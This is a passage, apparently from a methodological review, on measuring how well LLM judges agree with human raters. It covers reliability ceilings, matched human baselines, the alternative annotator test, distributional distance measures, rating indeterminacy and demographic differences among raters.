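If a judge makes no errors, its true correlation and its reliability are both 1, so its observed correlation equals the square root of the human reliability. To estimate that reliability, *Right Order, Wrong Scale* splits the raters into random halves 200 times and correlates the halves' average scores for each occupation. The median correlation is 0.049. Because a full group is more reliable than half of it, the standard adjustment raises the estimate to 0.093, which puts the ceiling on a judge's observed correlation at 0.30. The paper treats this ceiling as only a rough guide, partly because an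 occupation's average also depends on which tasks the raters saw. For broader families of occupations, the reliability is 0.731, which would put the ceiling at 0.85.

### How averaging raises the AI's score

When researchers average several people's ratings, some of the random errors cancel. The AI's correlation with the average is therefore higher than its correlation with one person:

correlation with the mean of k raters = correlation with one rater × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r))

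Here r is the correlation between two people's scores. To see where the formula comes from, suppose that each person's scores have a variance of 1. Averaging k people's scores doesn't change their covariance with the AI's scores (how strongly the two vary together), but it reduces the variance of the human scores to (1 + (k − 1)r) ÷ k. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it rises as the human variance falls.

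Suppose a study like *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which compares 42 AI judges with four pools of human raters, finds that an AI judge correlates 0.418 with a single person, while two people correlate 0.474 with each other. If the researcher averages three people's ratings, the AI's correlation with that average is 0.418 × √(3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.474)) = 0.519. The AI now seems to beat the human figure of 0.474, although its ratings have not changed.

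For a fair comparison, the person needs the same averaged target. The formula gives a fourth person a correlation of 0.588 with the mean of the other three, which puts the AI behind again:

| People in the average | AI judge | Another person | Judge with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 0.688 |
| 3 | 0.519 | 0.588 | 0.854 |
| 9 | 0.573 | 0.650 | 0.944 |
| No limit | 0.607 | 0.688 | 1.000 |

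The AI's score is 88% of the other person's in every row.

The last two columns are easy to confuse because papers call both a "human ceiling". *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates them separately, one for a model that is as noisy as a typical rater and one for a model with no noise. The difference can be large. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the fluency of language learners. Two raters' scores correlated only about 0.39. The formula predicted that one rater would correlate 0.60 with the 80-rater average, and the measured figure was 0.62. A system without errors could reach 0.99. A developer who took 0.99 as human performance would reject systems that do better than a typical rater, while using 0.39 would mean approving systems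 that do much worse.

The bottom row of the table also shows that an AI judge can be almost as good as one rater but a poor substitute for a panel of three. Averaging scores from more people reduces their random error. If an AI judge gives the same score every time, asking it again doesn't reduce its error, and its correlation with the human consensus stays at 0.607. The average of three people would correlate 0.854 with that consensus.

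### A matched human baseline

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested how much this matters in software engineering. They reanalysed three sets of human ratings:

- 1,163 short summaries of computer code, with three ratings each
- 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change in code, with six raters
- 124 pieces of Java code, which nine students rated for readability

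For each set, they used the best AI judge from the original study: GPT-4-turbo for summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. They used the median as the pooled label and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha.

The usual comparison sets the AI's agreement with the pooled label against the agreement among individual people. He and colleagues call the difference the raw gap. They replace the human figure with a matched baseline, which they calculate in three steps:

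1. Set one rater aside and take the median of the others' scores on each item.
2. Pair that rater's own score with this median.
3. Repeat for every rater, then calculate a single alpha from all the pairs.

For code readability, Mistral Large had an agreement of 0.28 with the pooled label, while the students had 0.23 with one another. The matched baseline, which gives the students the same kind of target as the AI, was 0.40. This removes the evidence for an AI lead, but it doesn't establish that the students were ahead, because the difference between 0.28 and 0.40 isn't statistically significant with only 124 pieces of code.

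A second method avoids pooling and treats the AI as one more rater. It averages the alphas for all pairs of people, then averages the alphas between the AI and each person. For readability, the averages are 0.18 for people and 0.11 for the AI. He and colleagues made nine such comparisons over all items, covering several criteria and two programming languages for the summaries. People scored higher in all nine by both methods, and the pairwise interval included zero only for readability.

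The matched baseline still slightly favours the AI. With nine raters, for example, the AI is compared with the median of all nine, while each person is compared with the median of the other eight. The averaging formula gives a rough estimate of this advantage. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.474, the extra rater raises the AI's score by about 6.5% in a panel of three and by less than 1% in a panel of nine. Because the advantage goes to the AI, it can't explain why people scored higher.

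### Items that people dispute

An overall figure also mixes items that everyone finds easy with items that divide people. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, separated the two. One of their datasets, MNLI, asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and five people labelled each pair. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet labelled each pair 20 times, and its most common label was then set against the human majority, again with alpha:

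| Items | Share of items | People with one another | AI with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The AI seems to match people overall only because it does better than they do on disputed items, and it falls short where people are unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in ratings of summaries and in preferences between chatbots. They also simulated a judge that picks labels at random. When enough items were disputed, even this judge could appear to agree with the human label better than people agreed with each other. Two people who disagree on an item have no agreement on it, so a random label can't do worse and may match one of them.

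Grouping items by how much people agree on them exposes errors on clear cases, which an overall score can hide. However, it also distorts the human agreement figures. Human agreement is 1.00 on the unanimous items and low on the disputed ones because the researchers sorted the items by human agreement, without using the AI's labels.

Suppose three people score an answer 1, 3 and 5. If each score is compared with the median of the other two (4, 3 and 2 respectively), the distances are 3, 0 and 3 points, an average of 2. The AI is compared with the median of all three scores, which is 3, and no score on a 1-to-5 scale is more than 2 points from that. Whatever the AI answers, it can't do worse on this item than the average person. A matched baseline alone doesn't solve this, because the score of the person set aside also helped classify the item as "disputed".

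He and colleagues use two controls for this effect. The first splits a panel of six into two groups of three. The researchers use one group's ratings to identify disputed items and only the other group's ratings in the comparison with the AI, then average the results over all 20 possible splits. The second control puts one rater in the AI's place as the judge and uses the remaining raters to identify disputed items and provide the labels. If that rater also appears to beat the panel, the AI's lead is not evidence of anything specific to AI.

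The first control matters for the commit messages, where one criterion was how well a message explains the reason for a change. On the disputed half of the messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. The matched baseline raised the human figure to 0.57, and GPT-4's lead of 0.06 wasn't significant. The lead shrank to 0.03 when one group of raters selected the items and another served as the baseline. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 in the pairwise comparison, but the same people selected the items and served as the baseline in that test.

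The code summaries had only three ratings each, too few to split, so He and colleagues used the second control. On summaries whose coverage of the code was disputed, GPT-4-turbo led the matched baseline by 0.43 in both Java and Python. When a human rater took the AI's place, the person led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. On the same items and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo's lead was smaller than the person's, at 0.26 in Java and 0.30 in Python. The AI's apparent superiority therefore comes from how the items were chosen.

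The distortion on unanimous items works against the AI. He et al. checked this by selecting items on which five of the six commit-message raters agreed, then testing the sixth. The sixth rater's agreement with the others was 0.93 on how well messages described a change and 0.76 on how well they explained it, rather than 1.00. GPT-4 still scored significantly lower. The same distortion probably explains some of the drop from 1.00 to 0.83 in the MNLI data, so that drop overstates how far the AI falls below a typical person on clear cases.

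### Newer models

He and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on the same items. The table shows each judge's agreement with the pooled label beside the matched human baseline:

| Criterion | Held-out person | Original AI judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary content, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Summary content, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
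| Summary conciseness, Java | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| Summary conciseness, Python | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Summary fluency, Java | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Summary fluency, Python | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Commit message: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message: why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

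All 27 scores for the newer models are significantly below the human baseline. Claude Opus 4.8 beats the original judge on four of the nine criteria, and the other two models each beat it on two.

The researchers reused prompts that the earlier studies had chosen for older models. Alpha also penalises a model that ranks the items sensibly but gives them lower marks than people did. The results therefore don't show that the newer models understand code less well than GPT-4 did.

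The choice of measure matters here too. He and colleagues propose a summary score called Human-Ceiling Agreement, on which 0 means the AI is as far from individual people's ratings as a random scorer, and 1 means it is as close to them as they are to one another. The score gives more weight to items on which people agree and ignores those on which random scores come as close to people's ratings as other people's ratings do. On readability, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.85 and Mistral Large 0.82, although Opus was well behind on alpha. The intervals overlap widely, and the students' ratings were only slightly closer to one another than random scores would have been, so these ratings can't establish which model judges readability better.

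### A test for replacing a rater

A developer who wants to replace people with an AI judge needs a decision, and a table of agreement figures doesn't supply one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure that ends in a yes or no. It needs at least three people and about 50 to 100 items:

1. Set one person aside. On each item, measure how well the AI's answer matches the remaining people, for example by the share of them who gave the same label. Do the same for the person set aside.
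2. Find the share of items on which the AI does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the AI. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, since human ratings cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the AI's share is higher than the person's reduced share by more than chance would explain.
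5. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of people against whom the AI succeeds, and the AI passes if this is at least 0.5.

The allowance can decide the outcome. Suppose on 100 items the AI is closer to the other people 15 times, the person is closer 20 times, and they tie 65 times. Ties count for both, so the AI's share is 0.80 and the person's is 0.85. With an allowance of 0.2, the AI needs to beat 0.65, and the test gives a p-value of about 0.007, so the AI "wins". With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value is about 0.20 and the AI fails. A win therefore means that the AI is not much worse than the person, and the AI can win even when the person is closer more often, as in this example. The larger allowance for experts reflects their cost, but it also lets the AI fall further below an expert than below a crowd worker and still pass.

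Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With a plain prompt, all six passed at guessing star ratings from restaurant reviews, and five passed at labelling how news articles frame climate change. None passed on SummEval or on MT-Bench, the source of the 80% result. Adding four worked examples to the prompt changed the outcome on SummEval, where GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate rose from 0 to 0.77 in tests with three annotators and 100 items. Counting results from all the prompting methods, at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets.

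Failing the test doesn't prove that the AI is worse than people. When people disagree a lot, it is hard to tell whether the AI or a person is closer to the rest of the group, and there is rarely enough evidence to conclude that the AI is. An AI that passes may also still be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for category labels, a judge that always gives the majority answer would do at least as well as every person on every item, even if the majority is wrong.

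The test also requires the same people to label many items, which crowd workers often don't do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly samples items with three human ratings each, replaces one rating per item with the AI's, and measures how much the panel's alpha changes. The AI passes if the panel's disagreement (1 minus alpha) very probably grows by less than a tenth. For a human alpha of 0.60, this means alpha must fall by less than 0.04.

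Of 201 combinations of model and dataset, 71 passed with one standard prompt and 95 with each model's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. On SummEval, it raised the panel's alpha from 0.60 to 0.65, so it agreed with the experts better than they agreed with one another. On a dataset about loneliness, alpha was 0.90 among people but no higher than 0.61 with any model on the panel.

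Omar and colleagues could check the test against correct answers on one dataset of labelled photographs. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works on clear-cut items, but most of the datasets have no known correct answers.

The test becomes unreliable when people hardly agree. A random rater affects two of the three pairs in a panel, so it cuts alpha to about a third. If human alpha is 0.60, it falls by 0.40, ten times the permitted loss of 0.04. If human alpha is 0.09, it falls by only 0.06, which is within the permitted loss of 0.09, so a random judge can pass. In the simulations, random judges began to pass when human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

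### What counts as "human-like"?

The *Judge's Verdict* study, which required a correlation of 0.80 before it compared kappas, uses a looser standard. It takes the difference between the AI's average kappa with three human experts and the experts' average kappa with one another (0.801), then divides it by the standard deviation of the human kappas. A model within one standard deviation of the human average is "human-like", and a model more than one standard deviation above it is "super-consistent". Of 54 models, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

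Three people form only three pairs, so the width of the band depends on just three kappas. If these were 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge would need a kappa between about 0.79 and 0.81 to count as human-like. If they were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, anything from 0.72 to 0.88 would count. The standard is therefore easier to meet when one expert disagrees more with the others. The alternative annotator test, by contrast, is harder to pass when results are uncertain, because it requires evidence that the AI is good enough.

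The human benchmark also changes with the model in the group. The paper gives this as the reason that Llama 3.1 405B has a published score 0.31 standard deviations *above* the human level, even though its kappa of 0.790 is below the human average of 0.801. Presumably each expert's average includes agreement with the AI, so a weak AI judge would lower the standard it has to meet.

The first hurdle is also lenient, because it compares the judge with the average of the three experts. If two experts' ratings correlate at about 0.80, the averaging formula predicts that another expert's ratings would correlate at 0.86 with the average of three. A judge that correlates at 0.80 with that average therefore agrees with it less than another expert would.

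*Judge's Verdict* leaves open whether its "super-consistent" judges are more reliable than people or ignore nuances that people disagree about. By Spearman's formula, if two people correlate 0.80, a judge with no errors would correlate √0.80 = 0.89 with each of them. A judge can therefore exceed the human figure just by making fewer random errors. It can also reach 0.80 with no random errors but a systematic fault that lowers its true correlation with people to 0.89, so agreement at the human level doesn't show that the AI makes human-like mistakes.

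### When two groups of people disagree

All these baselines assume that the human raters come from one suitable group. Wong and colleagues show how to check whether a second group would give the same ratings. They used four million judgments of facial expressions, made by raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur who saw the same videos and instructions.

Their measure, cross-kappa, works like Cohen's kappa but compares each rating from one group only with ratings from the other:

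cross-kappa = 1 − (disagreement between the groups ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Noise within each group lowers cross-kappa even if the groups see the expressions in the same way. Wong and colleagues therefore adapt Spearman's correction:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa ÷ √(kappa within group 1 × kappa within group 2)

A value near 1 means that the groups differ no more than two samples of the same people would.

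| Emotion and cities | Kappa within each city | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe, Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment, Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

For sadness, raters in different cities agree almost as well as raters within the same city. The low cross-kappa for awe mostly reflects noise within each city, though the normalised value is sensitive to small errors. It is cross-kappa divided by about 0.12, so an error of 0.02 in cross-kappa would change it by 0.17. For contentment, the raters within each city are fairly consistent, but the two groups don't agree with each other at all, so an AI judge could match the raters in Mexico City or those in Kuala Lumpur, but not both.

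The same calculation can compare people with an AI judge if repeated runs of the AI serve as the second group. An AI that gives the same ratings on every run has a kappa of 1 within its group, so the correction removes only the noise in the human ratings and leaves the AI's systematic difference from those raters.

A pass in one of the replacement tests can hide such a split. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, even though it didn't represent the smaller one. They advise running the test separately within each group if the smaller group matters.

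If an AI is compared with the wrong group of people, neither correcting for noise nor using a larger model can fix the comparison. Narayanan's AI judge tracked the experts' judgments but not the crowd workers', and a version 64 times larger still didn't match the crowd workers.

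## How is the gap measured when an item has no single right answer?

Suppose a chatbot tells a user, "As I already said, save the file first." Six out of ten people judge the reply acceptable, and four judge it rude. Scoring against the majority label would count any AI judge that says "rude" as wrong. Whether that is fair depends on why the people disagreed.

Some of the four may have made an error, such as clicking the wrong button. The task may also be unclear. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* calls a task ambiguous if it lacks context, such as whether the user had already received the advice, and vague if it relies on a poorly defined concept, such as "rude". Or all ten may understand the reply and the question the same way but differ over how much politeness a chatbot owes its users. More information wouldn't remove this kind of principled disagreement.

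A majority label discards different information depending on why raters disagree. If three raters each make a random error on 10% of items, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%, so the label mostly discards noise. When the item or rubric is unclear, it discards evidence that the question needs rewriting. When raters disagree on principle, it discards a position that some people hold for good reasons.

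### How much disagreement is error?

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two large collections of preferences between chatbot answers. People disagreed on over 30% of the items, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. The votes alone don't reveal the cause, so *VariErr NLI* (2024) has annotators give a reason for each label and later check whether the reasons are valid. If annotators reject their own reason for a label, the label counts as an error.

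Principled disagreement occurs when raters agree about the facts but weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), pairs of human raters agreed on which answer was stronger on a given attribute in 92% of comparisons (1,003 of 1,087), but agreed on the overall winner in only 62% (246 of 396). People disagreed on nearly all of the study's 23 cases, so these rates don't describe ordinary items.

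The share of error also depends on the standard used to judge the labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that ambiguous items were about nine times more likely than clear ones to have a wrong label when "wrong" meant differing from the consensus. When labels were judged by each rater's own standard, errors were less likely on ambiguous items than on clear ones. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the study used the pattern of labels to decide which items were ambiguous.

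AI judges tend to disagree with people on the same items that people disagree about among themselves. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which tested 13 models, attributes much of this to ambiguity in the texts or instructions. That is plausible, but difficult texts also cause more mistakes, so the overlap doesn't rule out AI error.

### Matching a person or matching the split

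A researcher can compare rating distributions instead of pooled labels. A rating distribution is the share of raters, or of repeated AI runs, giving an item each possible rating. For the chatbot's reply, the human distribution is 60% acceptable and 40% rude.

When 60% of people call an item "acceptable" and 40% call it "rude", an AI judge that always answers "acceptable" (the majority judge) matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A judge that answers "acceptable" in 60% of its runs and "rude" in 40% (the matching judge) matches a random person 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, which is also how often two random people agree. The majority judge scores higher on accuracy, although the matching judge gives the two answers in the same proportions as the group.

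Distances between distributions give the opposite result. The simplest is total variation, which *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) uses to compare models with survey respondents:

total variation = ½ × the sum of |human share − AI share| over all labels

It is the share of ratings that would have to change to make the two distributions equal. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts labels drawn from another:

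KL(human, AI) = the sum of human share × log(human share ÷ AI share)

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and it is infinite if people use a label that the AI never gives. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems. It averages the two distributions, calculates the KL divergence from each one to that average, and takes the mean of the two results. With logarithms to base 2, it ranges from 0 to 1.

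| Measure | Majority judge | Matching judge |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a random person | 60% | 52% |
| Total variation | 0.40 | 0 |
| KL (human, AI) | infinite | 0 |
| KL (AI, human) | 0.74 | 0 |
| JS divergence | 0.24 | 0 |

None of these distances takes the order of the labels into account. Suppose everyone gives an answer 2 out of 5, while one AI judge gives it 3 and another gives it 5. Total variation is 1 for both judges. Wasserstein distance, also known as earth mover's distance, counts how far the ratings have to move:

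Wasserstein distance = the sum, over each point on the scale, of |human share at or below it − AI share at or below it|

It is 1 for the judge that gave 3 and 3 for the judge that gave 5.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives a real example of how an average can hide differences between groups. Four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was, from 1 to 5. The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, so a judge that predicted 2.5 would seem equally close to both. But the Wasserstein distance between the groups' ratings is one full point on the scale.

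### When is each aim right?

Accuracy is the right aim if the AI has to give one verdict per item and every mismatch with a person is equally bad, because the majority verdict disagrees with the fewest people. A developer who wants to know how many people will object, or which items to send to a human, needs the distribution of human judgments. Suppose a company blocks any reply that at least 30% of people find rude. It would block the reply about the file if it used the matching judge's answers, but not if it used the majority judge's. If 100 replies each split people 60 to 40, the majority judge would rate all of them acceptable, even though 40% of the human ratings were "rude".

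A small distance doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that these measures test the match with the human distribution rather than the quality of decisions. If people split 60 to 40, a judge that reports 45 to 55 reverses the majority, even though its total variation from the human split is 0.15. A judge that reports 90 to 10 gets the majority right with a total variation of 0.30.

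An AI's confidence does not measure human disagreement either. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives the majority label with 100% confidence on an item that split annotators 60–40. This confidence is perfectly calibrated if the majority label counts as the truth, but it suggests that nobody disagrees.

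An AI judge can provide both a single verdict and the split in judgments by reporting a percentage for each label instead of picking a label at random. A user who needs one verdict can take the label with the higher percentage, but a user given only the label "acceptable" can't tell that the split was 60–40.

### How few ratings distort the distance

Researchers never see the true human distribution, only a sample of raters. If a judge reports exactly 60% and 40% but only three people rate the item, the human sample can be 100–0, 67–33, 33–67 or 0–100. None of these equals 60–40, so the measured distance is always above zero. The table shows the average total variation that a researcher would find for three judges if 60% of the population says "acceptable":

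| Human ratings per item | Judge reports 60–40 | Judge reports 80–20 | Judge reports 100–0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

With one rating per item, total variation is 1 minus the rate at which the judge matches a person, so it ranks the judges in the wrong order. With three ratings, the order is right, but the perfect judge appears to have a sizeable gap. Adding more items doesn't remove this bias, because it affects each item in the same direction. Estimating the AI's distribution from only a few runs adds a similar bias.

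A researcher can estimate the bias by comparing random groups of people with one another, each group as large as the human sample in the AI comparison. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) made a similar comparison using items with about 1,000 human labels each. The KL divergence between small samples and the full set fell quickly as the samples grew and was very low by 15 or 20 labels.

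The number of ratings needed per item depends on the purpose. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models on labels from different numbers of people. Labels from three people per item gave 81% of the improvement in KL divergence that labels from 100 people gave, but ranking items by how much people disagree on them took about 20 people per item to reach 89%. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that a fixed budget ranks whole systems more reliably with one rating on each of many items than with two ratings on half as many. A dataset built to rank systems may therefore have too few ratings per item to measure distributions.

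### Forced choice and every reasonable answer

Even thousands of ratings can mislead if raters have to choose one answer when they find several reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a rater finds more than one answer reasonable. They compare forced choice, where the rater picks one option, with a response set, where the rater selects every reasonable option.

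Suppose 30% of people find only "rude" a reasonable description of the chatbot's reply, 30% find only "acceptable" reasonable, and 40% find both reasonable. If everyone has to choose one, and three quarters of the last group choose "acceptable", the result is the familiar split of 60% acceptable and 40% rude. That split doesn't show that 70% of people think "rude" is a reasonable description.

Now compare two hypothetical AI judges over many runs:

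| | Only "rude" | Only "acceptable" | Both | Says "rude" if forced | Accepts "rude" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Judge A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge B | 40% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |

Judge A has the same response sets as people but usually says "rude" when both answers are reasonable. Judge B never finds both reasonable. Judge B gets a perfect score on forced choice and would rank first on any of the distances above. But a company that wants to block replies that at least half of people could reasonably call rude would make the right decision only with Judge A.

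Guerdan and colleagues express this as a decomposition of the human ratings:

forced-choice shares = F × (E × stable response-set shares)

A rater's stable response set contains the answers they would accept if they worked carefully. The error table E gives the chance that a rater reports a different set through inattention. F gives the chance that a rater who accepts a certain set picks each option in it when forced to choose one. In the example, there are no errors, and 75% of the people who accept both answers choose "acceptable". Many combinations of F and response sets produce the same forced choices, so a researcher can't infer them from those choices alone. The model also assumes that everyone who accepts the same set for an item chooses from it in the same way, which may not hold across groups of raters.

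The experiments covered 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Standard validation with forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. An early version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, reported 34% from a smaller experiment.

The 31% figure depends on a simulation, because the existing datasets contained only people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues simulated what else people would have accepted, trying a range of values based on the AI judges' own response sets. The result shows that the usual validation can fail badly under plausible conditions, but not how often it does so with real raters.

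The proposed remedies take little extra work. A clearly defined "maybe" option removes the problem for yes-or-no questions. Where forced-choice ratings already exist, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items was enough to estimate F and select judges almost as well as with complete data. If researchers have only forced-choice ratings, KL (human, AI) was usually the best of the ordinary measures.

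### Do AI judges reproduce human splits?

The measured gap depends heavily on how researchers obtain the AI's distribution of answers. They can read the probabilities that the model assigns to each label, run the model many times and count its answers, or ask it what percentage of people would choose each label. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that label probabilities are usually much more concentrated than human opinion. Counted answers can also be too concentrated. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) asked a model for travel destinations. One request for percentages covered 34 or 35 destinations, while repeated requests for a single destination returned very few. The JS divergence between the two distributions was over 0.6, though both came from the same model.

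Asking a model for percentages usually matches the split in human answers better than asking it for a label repeatedly. Ni and colleagues compared the two methods in 120 settings, with tasks such as detecting hate speech and choosing the more helpful chatbot answer. On a random sample of items, stated percentages were closer to the human split in 92.5% of settings. Repeated answers were better at predicting the majority label in most settings. Part of this result comes from the prompts, because the repeated runs asked for the *most likely* human label. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would give the majority label every time, so its answers would show no disagreement.

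*BehaviorBench* (2026) also found that asking models for percentages was generally more accurate than counting their simulated answers, here measured by Wasserstein distance. Models trained on human behaviour were an exception. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when researchers counted its simulated answers and last when they asked it for percentages.

When a model states what percentage of people would give each rating, it is predicting their ratings, not judging the item repeatedly itself. It could correctly predict that 40% of people will find a reply rude and still call the reply acceptable every time. Researchers can therefore use stated percentages to predict people's ratings, and repeated verdicts to see how the AI judge will behave in use.

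The forecasts in Ni and colleagues' study were weak. The best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.46 for hate speech and 0.23 for chatbot preferences, although noise in the human ratings also limits these figures. The study separately tested items where the minority held between a third and a half of the votes. Always answering "50%" on these items would miss the human share by at most 0.17. Averaged over model sizes, every prompting method missed by more, from 0.19 to 0.29.

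Models that had learned long reasoning from problems with checkable answers did particularly badly on these divisive items. They beat comparable models without that training in only 18% of comparisons. In most of the examples the researchers read, the reasoning models reasoned as if all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. Asking the comparison models to reason step by step usually helped, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 models from early 2025, and later models may differ.

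### Whose ratings count?

A distribution of ratings can show that 40% of people disagree, but not who they are. Suppose an AI judge agrees with 85% of the ratings from a group of 90 people and 55% of the ratings from a group of 10. The pooled agreement is 82%, which hides how poorly the judge matches the smaller group.

Occhipinti and colleagues looked for such differences in 43,402 ratings from 971 people, who judged the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They compared each group's distribution of ratings with those of 23 open models. When not told whose view to take, the models were closest to White and college-educated raters. The ratings of models trained to follow instructions were on average about 0.19 points further from Black raters than from White raters on the five-point scale. The models' distance from men and from women was almost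 the same.

Fewer people from minority groups rated each text, and small samples inflate distances, so sample size could explain part of this result. The researchers repeated the comparison with equal numbers of raters. The gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for the instruction-trained models and for most of the others.

Telling the instruction-trained models to answer as a member of a group made little difference on average, but it moved them slightly closer to White raters and to men, and further from Black raters, Asian raters and women. Agreement fell most on offensiveness. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored the comments 0.052 higher than the overall average, but the prompt to answer as a Black person raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, but the prompt to answer as a woman raised the scores by 0.039. The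 models' scores seem to reflect a stereotype that certain groups take offence more easily. All 23 models had at most 70 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

Researchers can check for such gaps only if a dataset records who gave each rating. Narayanan examined 13 datasets and other resources for testing AI judges and found that few kept separate ratings from two identifiable groups for the same items. Each group also needs enough people. A split between four men and four women, as in the Reddit example, is weak evidence about men and women in general.

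### When a single standard is better

The target shouldn't always include human disagreement. In an earlier example, GPT-4 wrongly chose 20 over 19 as the number of integers that satisfy an inequality. If 40% of people made the same mistake, a judge that reproduced their split would be wrong 40% of the time. Such a judge might help a teacher predict exam results, but it would be a poor choice for marking the exam.

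A rubric can also settle a question that first seemed open. If the chatbot's developer decides that any reply that blames the user is rude, then "As I already said" is probably rude, which would make the four people in the minority right. A judge that reported a 60–40 split would then be wrong, and so would one that followed the majority. In this case, it matters more to apply the rule consistently than to reflect everyone's sense of politeness.

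Sometimes people already share a standard. The nine raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* agreed so closely that their average score is a sensible target.

Even experts may disagree about how to judge an item. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners marked essays from the Thai bar exam. On three contested answers, one examiner gave marks between 1 and 2, while the other two gave marks between 6 and 8. Using the median would discard the strict examiner's reading, and the mean would be about 5, a mark that none of them gave. An AI judge's distance from either figure would be hard to interpret until the examiners decided which reading of the law should earn marks.

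## Is the AI stricter, noisier or responding to different features?

Suppose an essay deserves 74 out of 100 and an AI judge gives it 63. The AI may be strict with every essay or reluctant to give high marks. It may also have marked this essay down for being short, or it may give a different mark on every run. These causes need different remedies, but a single agreement figure mixes them together. A simple model separates them:

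AI mark = AI's average mark + slope × (true mark − average true mark) + effects of features + random error

The true mark is the average that a very large panel of suitable people would give. Suppose the average essay deserves 62, the AI's average mark is 60 and the slope is 0.5. The essay is 12 points better than average, but the AI raises its mark by only 6. The 11 missing points then break down like this:

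| Part of the gap | Points lost | Data that identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 2 | AI and human marks for the same essays |
| Scale compression (a slope below 1) | 6 | A second, independent human mark for each essay |
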